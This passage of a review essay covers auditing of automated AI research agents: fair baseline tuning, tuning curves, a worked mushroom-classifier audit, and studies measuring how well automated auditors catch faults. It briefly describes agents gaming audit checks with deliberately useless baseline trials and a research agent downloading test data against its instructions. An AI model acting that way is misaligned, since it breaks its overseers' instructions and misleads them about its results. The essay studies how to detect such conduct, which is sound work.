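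Tests of single components can mislead in a similar way, because one part of a system can hide the effect of another. Alzahrani also tested an automated investor that contained no language model. Telling its scenario generator the true state of the market had no detectable benefit, although the information was valuable. The generator reproduced only 29 percent of the true difference in average returns between good periods and crises, so most of the information never reached the part that chose the portfolio. Auditors who remove a component and see no change should record its effect as unresolved unless they can rule out that another part hid it.

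### What checklists already ask for

Several items in *REFORMS*, a 32-item checklist, correspond to steps of the audit. Researchers have to explain how they split their data, selected the final model, tuned the hyperparameters and chose appropriate baselines. Other items cover data leakage, uncertainty estimates and a script that reproduces all the results. The checklist is meant for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, not for research on machine-learning methods, though *REFORMS* says parts of it could be useful there.

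*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for language-processing research that also includes reporting the number of tuning trials and the range of each hyperparameter. In its random sample of 50 papers with experiments from a 2018 conference, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10 percent reported the number of trials and 8 percent the ranges.

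A completed checklist can reveal that a comparison was unequal, but only new runs can show how much of the gain came from the inequality. Those runs can take a lot of work even when the original researchers help. *REFORMS* describes a special issue of the journal *Socius* whose editors tried to reproduce the results of 12 papers. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, the editors had reproduced the results of seven.

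### A worked audit

In an invented example, an agent proposes a new loss for a network that identifies mushrooms in photographs. It reports 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 76.8 percent for the standard loss, and concludes that the new loss improves accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Its log lists 60 tuning trials for the new loss and one for the standard loss.

The auditor restates the claim as a comparison in which the new loss gives a higher average accuracy than the other loss with the same data, network and tuning budget. The log shows that both losses used the same photographs and network, but that the agent tuned only one of them, so it hasn't established its claim. The auditor can find this without any new training, but the finding doesn't show that the claim is false.

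The auditor then tunes the standard loss with 60 trials, choosing the best setting on the validation set. It also tries a simple method, a nearest-neighbor classifier on features from a pretrained network. This classifier scores well below the networks trained with either loss, so the audit continues with only the two losses. The auditor trains a network with each loss on ten fresh seeds and scores all 20 networks on photographs the agent has never had access to.

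| | Agent's report (%) | Audit, mean of 10 seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New loss | 78.0 (60 trials) | 77.8 (60 trials) |
| Standard loss | 76.8 (1 trial) | 77.7 (60 trials) |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.1 |

If the standard deviation σ between seeds is 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference is

σ√(2/N) = 0.4 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.18

The auditor estimates σ from only 20 runs, so it multiplies the standard error by 2.10 instead of the usual 1.96. The 95 percent interval is then 0.1 ± 0.38, or about −0.3 to 0.5.

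The difference shrank by 1.1 points. If the new photographs are as hard as the old ones, 0.9 points came from the standard loss scoring higher and 0.2 from the new loss scoring lower. Tuning probably explains most of the 0.9, but some of it may be luck, because the agent had run the standard loss only once.

Alzahrani uses four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved and not evaluated. In the mushroom case, the claim of a 1.2-point gain is unsupported because the interval excludes 1.2 points. Whether the new loss has a small advantage is unresolved. The auditor has no clear gain to explain, so it doesn't remove components and marks their effects as not evaluated.

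Alzahrani also records the conditions under which each verdict holds. The mushroom verdicts apply to one network, one collection of photographs and a budget of 60 trials. The interval covers only the variation between seeds, not between tuning searches or sets of photographs.

More runs would narrow the interval, but reducing it to ±0.1 points would take about 123 runs of each loss. The auditor should therefore decide before the final runs what the smallest gain that matters would be. Even without those extra runs, the audit takes 80 training runs, compared with the agent's 61, so it makes sense to check the logs for every claim and do the full audit only for claims that someone intends to rely on.

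### Why equal tuning is hard to define

Even when each loss gets 60 trials, the result also depends on which settings the auditor tunes and over what range. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, concluded that this choice may be the most important reason published comparisons rank optimizers differently.

Their main example was Adam, from which the AdamW optimizer was developed. In simplified form, Adam changes each weight by

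step = α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and most researchers leave it at 10⁻⁸. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is approximately (α/ε)m, which has the same form as a step of the older momentum optimizer. Adam can therefore approximate the momentum optimizer, so with enough tuning it should never do worse.

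An earlier study had found that Adam did worse than simpler optimizers on image classification. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result when they tuned only the initial learning rate, as that study had done. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In another comparison, Adam did worse than the momentum optimizer until they tuned all the settings, and then it did better. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude, so an auditor who left ε at its default could run hundreds of trials and still underestimate Adam's performance.

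Searching the same range for both methods can still favor one of them, because settings that share a name may need different values in each method. Suppose good settings make up 20 percent of the range for the new loss but only 2 percent for the standard loss. Sixty random trials will almost certainly find a good setting for the new loss, but have only about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of finding one for the standard loss.

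Choi and colleagues instead gave each optimizer its own range. They usually started with a wide range, used the results to choose a narrower one, and checked that the best values were not at its edge. Sometimes they chose badly and had to try again. An automated auditor could follow the same procedure and count the exploratory runs as part of the budget. But Choi and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't measure how much their experience had helped them choose the ranges. Such experience favors old methods, which people have been tuning for years, over new ones that only their inventors have tuned.

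The auditor also has to choose a unit for the budget. If training takes 50 percent longer with the new loss, 60 trials of it take as long as 90 trials of the standard loss. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends measuring the budget as the number of trials multiplied by the average compute per trial. That is a good default when compute is the main constraint, but it leaves out the time someone spends writing and debugging the code.

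### The expected best score

An auditor doesn't have to pick a single budget. Dodge, Card and colleagues showed how to estimate the best validation score to expect from any number of trials n, up to the number already run. If the trials are independent random draws from the search range, then

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

V is the score of one random trial, and the sum runs over the observed scores v. As with the best of n seeds, the chance that all n trials score at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, so the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly v. The auditor estimates P(V ≤ v) and P(V < v) from the observed scores.

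Suppose four trials score 70, 74, 76 and 77. For two trials (n = 2), the formula gives these scores weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 75.7. It is 74.3 for one trial and 76.5 for four. Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials gives a tuning curve. The mushroom agent in effect compared a point far along the new loss's curve with a point near the start of the standard loss's.

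The curves of two methods sometimes cross. Dodge, Card and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about 10 trials, and the network did better with more. A claim that one is better therefore needs a stated budget. The unit of the budget also matters, because a trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU. Ten trials of the network took as long as about 250 of logistic regression.

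Tuning curves can also give a rough idea of how much tuning a published method received when there is no log. Dodge, Card and colleagues retuned four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 random trials to match its published score, while the original paper's proposed model needed about 20, so the baseline may have been tuned less. However, the original researchers probably tuned by hand, and a different search range would have changed both numbers.

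*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula is slightly biased. It treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so it can count the same trial twice. Without replacement, the expected best of two from the four scores above is 76.2 instead of 75.7. But removing the bias may not lead to better decisions. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

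Having too few trials is a bigger problem. When Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials, whether one classifier ever appeared to overtake the other depended on the sample. They developed confidence bands that contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. They tentatively call the evidence strong if the two methods' bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if one band only excludes the other method's estimated curve. With 48 trials per method and 80 percent bands, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget.

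An auditor could apply that rule automatically, but not to the agent's own trials. The agent chose each trial after seeing earlier results, so they are not independent random draws. To compare full curves, the auditor would have to run a random search for the new loss as well, which adds 60 runs in the mushroom case.

### Objections and replies

An auditor expected to find false gains could keep tuning the baseline until the gain disappears. Fixing the tuning budget before seeing any results prevents this. Dodge, Card and colleagues also point out that if a new method beats a baseline that had more tuning, its advantage doesn't depend on the budget, but if it loses, the extra tuning may be the reason. An auditor can therefore use a heavily tuned baseline to confirm a gain but not to reject one.

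This doesn't remove the advantage that an old method gets from well-known search ranges. The auditor could tune the baseline twice, once with the usual ranges and once with wide ones. If the new method beats only the baseline tuned over wide ranges, the gain probably has little practical value, because users of the old method already know the better settings. The idea behind the new method might still be good, since its best ranges may not be known yet.

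The auditor may also miss the same things as the agent, especially if both use the same language model. A model that tends to overlook a strong older method when planning an experiment will probably overlook it again in an audit. A different model may help only partly, because it was probably trained on many of the same papers.

This matters less for the parts of the audit that ordinary code can do, such as counting trials, running seeds and calculating intervals. For choosing baselines, the auditor could start from a list that researchers in the field maintain, like the tuned community baselines that Rendle and colleagues proposed. It could also compare the baseline's results with those from a second, independent implementation, which is how the DeepSpeed bug was exposed. Researchers can look for the remaining blind spots by planting known faults in reports and counting how many the auditor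 finds.

Agents may also learn to satisfy the checks without making fair comparisons. If the auditor counts trials, an agent could run 60 baseline trials with learning rates that never work, which would make the counts equal but leave the baseline weak. The auditor would expose this by retuning the baseline itself, so agents would gain little from it if they couldn't predict which claims would get a full audit. The audit succeeds if agents respond by tuning their baselines properly.

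Repeated submissions are harder to handle, because an agent that submits enough useless methods will eventually get one through by luck. Each result also reveals a little about the test set, so later methods are no longer tested on fully unseen data. The auditor should therefore limit and count submissions, require stronger evidence as they accumulate, and replace the test set from time to time. The auditor also has to run outside the agent's control. When Alzahrani bypassed the automated investor's built-in check, the results did not visibly change, so nobody could have detected the bypass from the scores alone.

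The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can afford to repeat the largest training runs, let alone tune their baselines. *RECLAIM* asks agents for the smallest meaningful experiment within a fixed compute budget, and an auditor could do the same. A small experiment can show that a baseline was poorly tuned, as it did for AdamW, but not how much of a gain remains at full size, since newer optimizers' advantage shrank as models grew. The auditor can give a verdict for the sizes it tested and mark the full-size claim as not evaluated.

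## How well automated audits have worked in tests

An auditor can check whether a report matches the code and logs behind it, and whether its comparison was fair. A report can pass one check and fail the other. The mushroom agent's report, for example, matched its log, but the comparison was unfair because the agent had tuned only one of the two losses. Another agent might run a fair comparison and then copy a number wrongly into its paper. Researchers have mostly tested audits that check a report against its code and logs, which are easier to score because the right answer is usually in those files.

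### Simple baselines built by a language model

The test that comes closest to measuring fairness is *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, which examined whether a language model can supply a baseline that a paper left out. Claude Opus 5 received the training data for 36 prediction tasks from journal papers and wrote one script for each attempt. The script could run for 30 minutes on four processors, without a graphics processor, internet access or pretrained weights. The researchers made five attempts per task and measured what they call simple baseline strength:

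strength = (M_auto − M_trivial) / (M_published − M_trivial)

M_auto is the score of the model's baseline, M_published is the score the paper reported for its deep-learning method, and M_trivial is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method.

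One task was to estimate the force of a person's fingers from neural recordings. The trivial predictor had an error of 5.59, and the published method had an error of 1.95. The automatic baseline, a script that ran for at most half an hour, did slightly better than the published method. Its strength was 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91, since (1.91 − 5.59)/(1.95 − 5.59) is 1.01.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5 percent and the mean was 85.7 percent. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, nearly all because of ordinary programming bugs. These figures exclude those 23 attempts, and counting them as zero lowers only the mean, to 79.6 percent.

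A baseline with a strength of 95.5 percent can still have a much larger error than the published method. On a task about the energies of layered materials, the trivial predictor's error was 211.6 and the published method's was 9.6, so a baseline of that strength would have an error of about 18.7, almost twice the published one. On a task about solubility, where the trivial predictor's error was 1.10 and the published method's was 0.95, a baseline of the same strength would be practically as good as the published method.

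The baselines were also "simple" only in a loose sense. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and the restrictions on computing and pretrained weights were meant to keep it simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. If a small neural network matches a published one, the new method wasn't needed for that score, but deep learning may still have been.

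In at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the agent could read the published score in the task's documentation. This probably helped little, because the agent had only one run per attempt and never saw the test answers. Opus may also have seen some of the papers or datasets in training, which is harder to rule out. The sample included only studies with public data, so the one-third share of papers whose gains disappeared may not hold for journal papers in general.

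Nobody knows which of the 36 published gains were empty, so the study has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. When the automatic baseline loses, the published method may be better, or Opus may have built a weak baseline. On the finger-force task, for example, the baseline's strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15 in a separate experiment where the agent got the full text of the paper but not the task's documentation. The documentation specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. An auditor who relied on the weaker baseline would have concluded that the published method had a large advantage.

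More computing might reduce this risk. On nine tasks, the mean strength rose from 0.88 for a single attempt to 0.96 when the agent could revise its script for five hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. Single attempts use much less computing. In the main experiment, each one made an average of about 15 requests to the model and used at most half an hour of processor time.

### What an auditor needs to read

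A reviewer usually sees only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested whether the paper alone is enough to detect the four faults they had looked for in automated scientists. For each fault, they collected and hand-labeled 200 agent research projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults, including data leakage and the choice of a flattering measure, were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them in the code and logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each project.

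The model was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The table shows the share of faulty projects it caught and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone (%) | False alarms, paper alone (%) | Caught, with logs and code (%) | False alarms, with logs and code (%) |
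|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Choosing results by test score | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |

Even with the logs, the average false-alarm rate was 30 percent, which is a serious problem if faults are less common than in this test. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 agent-written papers and 100 of them have a particular fault. At the average rates, the auditor would flag 78 of those 100 papers, but also 270 of the 900 without the fault. Only 22 percent of the flagged papers would have the fault, so a flag could justify a closer look but not a rejection.

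Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found an even larger benefit from access to the records. Their research system saves a checkpoint at every step, and separate audit agents can search these checkpoints to find out where a claim came from. The researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars that vary in brightness, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims and scored the auditors by

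F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The best auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the checkpoints and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor did worse with only the report than if it had objected to every claim. A score of 0.965 means at most about two false alarms among the 25 unaltered claims, or about two misses among the altered ones.

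How the records are organized also matters. The same model did worse when it audited two other systems, whose records were less orderly. In one report, the researchers had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3 to 58.7 percent, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. In another, they had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was scattered through the logs of several experiments. Auditors need to know about this kind of reuse to judge whether a comparison was fair. However, the researchers were testing their own system's records against those of rivals, so an independent repeat would be useful.

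### Claims that nobody could check

*Beyond the Text* tested an auditor called ReAgent on the work of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve on the best published models. AutoSOTA's developers had released 188 repositories, each with an agent-written report, code and results. The researchers could not reliably check 92 of them, because a dataset or trained model was unavailable in 79, the code was missing in ten, and there was no report in three.

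They called these 92 repositories unverifiable instead of counting them as wrong. That is fair to AutoSOTA, but the error rates they found apply only to the other 96. ReAgent makes a similar distinction when it reruns an experiment. In one repository, it measured an image-quality score of 30.66, while the report gave 32.24. The full procedure could not run because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent recorded the result as blocked.

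*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of claims from the researchers' own system, XCIENTIST, and three others, on projects about agent memory, traffic forecasting and physics-informed neural networks. An automated auditor checked whether each claim matched the cited literature, the code or the experiments. The main measure, the "claim drift rate", combines claims that failed this check with claims that the auditor couldn't check. For one system's descriptions of what it had implemented in the memory project, the rate was 100 percent, although the auditor found no mismatches, because it lacked the evidence to decide on any of the 16 claims.

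The first audit covered 706 records across all four systems, with some claims appearing more than once because the auditor checked them in several ways. It confirmed 17 mismatches and could not verify 198 records. Half of the rival systems' records were unverifiable, compared with 7 percent of XCIENTIST's, so most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from documenting its work better.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely, including on the web, for evidence on the 198 records that the first audit couldn't check. It judged 135 supported and 35 mismatched, and left 28 undecided. If these judgments are right, most of the claims the first audit couldn't check were true, and that audit had confirmed only 17 of the 52 mismatches found in total.

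Human reviewers examined 20 selected records, kept the automated verdict in 14, and changed the other six to "supported". Five of those six claims had been unverifiable until the reviewers recovered records of the runs, and one had counted as a mismatch until they clarified what the cited paper covered. The 30 percent of verdicts that they overturned is not the auditor's error rate, because the records were not a random sample and the reviewers could look for evidence that the auditor had not seen. The changes do suggest that people should check a case before anyone treats missing evidence as a sign of a false claim.

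### Planted and natural errors

When researchers plant errors, they know which ones an audit should find, but agents may make different mistakes from the ones that people plant. *Beyond the Text* used errors that AutoSOTA's agents had made themselves. To identify these errors, three Claude models suggested possible problems in each repository, and three of the paper's authors checked every suggestion and inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing.

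Of the 96 repositories, 28 had at least one disagreement between the report and the code. The most common kind was code that differed substantially from the method described. One report credited a technique with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Seven repositories had data leakage.

ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 faulty repositories and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Codex, with the same material, caught 19 and wrongly flagged 47. A version of the auditor from Luo and colleagues, adapted to this task, caught all 28 but also flagged 66 of the sound ones, so it was hardly more informative than flagging everything. All three used GPT-5.4, so the differences came from their procedures. ReAgent's overall accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 71 percent for an auditor that never flagged anything.

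Some of the 66 false alarms may have been real faults. Luo and colleagues designed their auditor to look for poor methods, such as choosing results by test score, but the answer key recorded only disagreements between the report and the repository. An auditor would have lost points for correctly objecting to an unfair comparison.

The table compares these results with the tests on planted errors. The first row shows the limits implied by an F1 of 0.965, and the next two rows each show averages over two faults.

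| Auditor | Errors | Caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best auditor of Queen and colleagues | planted in single claims | at least 93 | at most 7 |
| Luo and colleagues, with logs and code | leakage and flattering measures, largely planted | 79.5 | 25.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, with logs and code | easy datasets and choice of results, largely natural | 77.0 | 34.5 |
| ReAgent | natural, in whole repositories | 82.1 | 23.5 |
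| Codex | natural, in whole repositories | 67.9 | 69.1 |

Planted errors seem easier to detect than natural ones, though the comparison is imperfect. Luo and colleagues' auditor did only slightly better on planted faults than on natural ones. The gap between the first row and ReAgent is larger, but those two tests used different models and projects and had different shares of faulty cases, which affects F1. If half of the AutoSOTA repositories had been faulty and ReAgent's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.80 instead of 0.69, still well below the first row's 0.965.

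There is good reason to expect such a gap. When researchers change a correct number in a report, the original is still in the records, and the auditor only has to find it. Deciding whether a program differs substantially from the method in a paper takes judgment, both from the auditor and from the people who write the answer key. If both miss a natural error, the auditor's measured detection rate is too high. This could easily happen in *Beyond the Text*, because language models made the first search for errors.

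Planted errors have the opposite problem, because researchers usually assume that everything they didn't change is correct. Queen and colleagues planted errors in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. The four reviewers who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found an average of 3.5.

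Of the 33 problems that the second group reported, 19 matched no planted error. Some of these were probably false alarms, and others may have been genuine errors. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. The study also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the checkpoints, because the first group had neither.

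An audit agent did find one important natural error in the same project. The research agent had downloaded test data against its instructions. The auditor traced the download to a particular round of research, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there with stricter controls. One case is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that these agents can find errors other than altered numbers.

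### Rerunning the experiments

Rerunning the code catches some errors that reading it would miss. ReAgent correctly judged whether a rerun supported the reported result in 87 of the 96 AutoSOTA repositories, compared with 76 for Codex. But a rerun alone would have passed some repositories whose code disagreed with the report. According to the researchers' own checks, there were eight of these among the 33 repositories that produced their reported scores. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code.

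A failed rerun is much harder to interpret. In *RECLAIM*, four agents each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The best success rate was 41 percent for papers with released code, data and trained models, and 15 percent for papers with no released code. *RECLAIM* had verified that the released material was accessible, so most of the failures probably reflect the agents' limits. An auditor that treated these failures as evidence against the papers would wrongly flag far too many of them.

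The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents seldom ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their budget, so giving the same agents more hours would not help much.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided which attempts had succeeded. Three people divided up the 396 attempts that had started and graded them without seeing the model's grades. The model's grades had an F1 of 0.82 against theirs. If the model and the people accepted about the same number of attempts, the people rejected roughly 13 of the 73 that the model had counted as successes. Only one person graded each attempt, so it is unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

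*RECLAIM* prices computing at $2 per hour on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, and allows at most 96 hours per paper. A rerun can cost up to $192, plus language-model charges. In the 48 attempts with the largest budget, the agents used only 6.2 percent of the allowed time, or about $12 of computing per attempt, but only one succeeded. An auditing model can read the records of a finished run in minutes, so it makes sense to read them first and rerun only what remains in doubt.

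### How a weak baseline passes every check

Even a successful reproduction may test only one side of a comparison. *RECLAIM* sets one score per paper for the agent to reach. One of the papers claims that a two-stage method improves prompt tuning for models that connect images with text. The agent succeeds if it gets close to the method's reported accuracy of 79.42 percent on a set of satellite images. But whether the method is an improvement also depends on how well older methods do, and the agent doesn't have to run any of them.

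One of the AutoSOTA repositories has a similar gap. Its reported detection score rose from 99.31 to 99.42 after twelve rounds of optimization, and ReAgent also obtained 99.42 when it reran the evaluation. The rerun confirms the score but doesn't show that the changes caused the gain. If the twelve versions were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, the best would be expected to beat the average by about 0.11 points, which is the size of the reported gain. Evaluating that version again with the same settings could reproduce a lucky score. The starting version might also have improved if someone had tuned it for twelve rounds.

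The mushroom agent's report would pass all of these checks. The code contains the new loss that the report describes, an auditor could trace both accuracies to real runs, and rerunning the saved settings would give about the same scores. If the agent chose its settings on the validation set and reported ordinary accuracy, it would also have avoided leakage, choosing results by test score and picking a flattering measure. The log shows the unequal tuning, but an auditor checking it for contradictions would find none.

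An automatic simple baseline probably wouldn't expose this fault either. A tuned version of the standard loss removed the gain, and a half-hour script without a graphics processor or pretrained weights might not perform nearly as well. Automatic baselines are better suited to finding a simple method that a paper left out than to showing that a strong method was poorly tuned.

*Beyond the Text* acknowledges that a repository can match its report perfectly and still contain an inappropriate experiment. None of these tests measured how often an auditor notices an untuned baseline. The studies that re-ran published methods could provide the correct answers for such a test. For example, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of an agent's gain on six benchmarks tuning alone could recover. An auditor could receive the agent's original report, code and logs for these benchmarks and estimate how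 much of each gain would survive a tuned baseline. The benchmarks where tuning recovered little would show how often the auditor wrongly dismisses a gain as the result of tuning.
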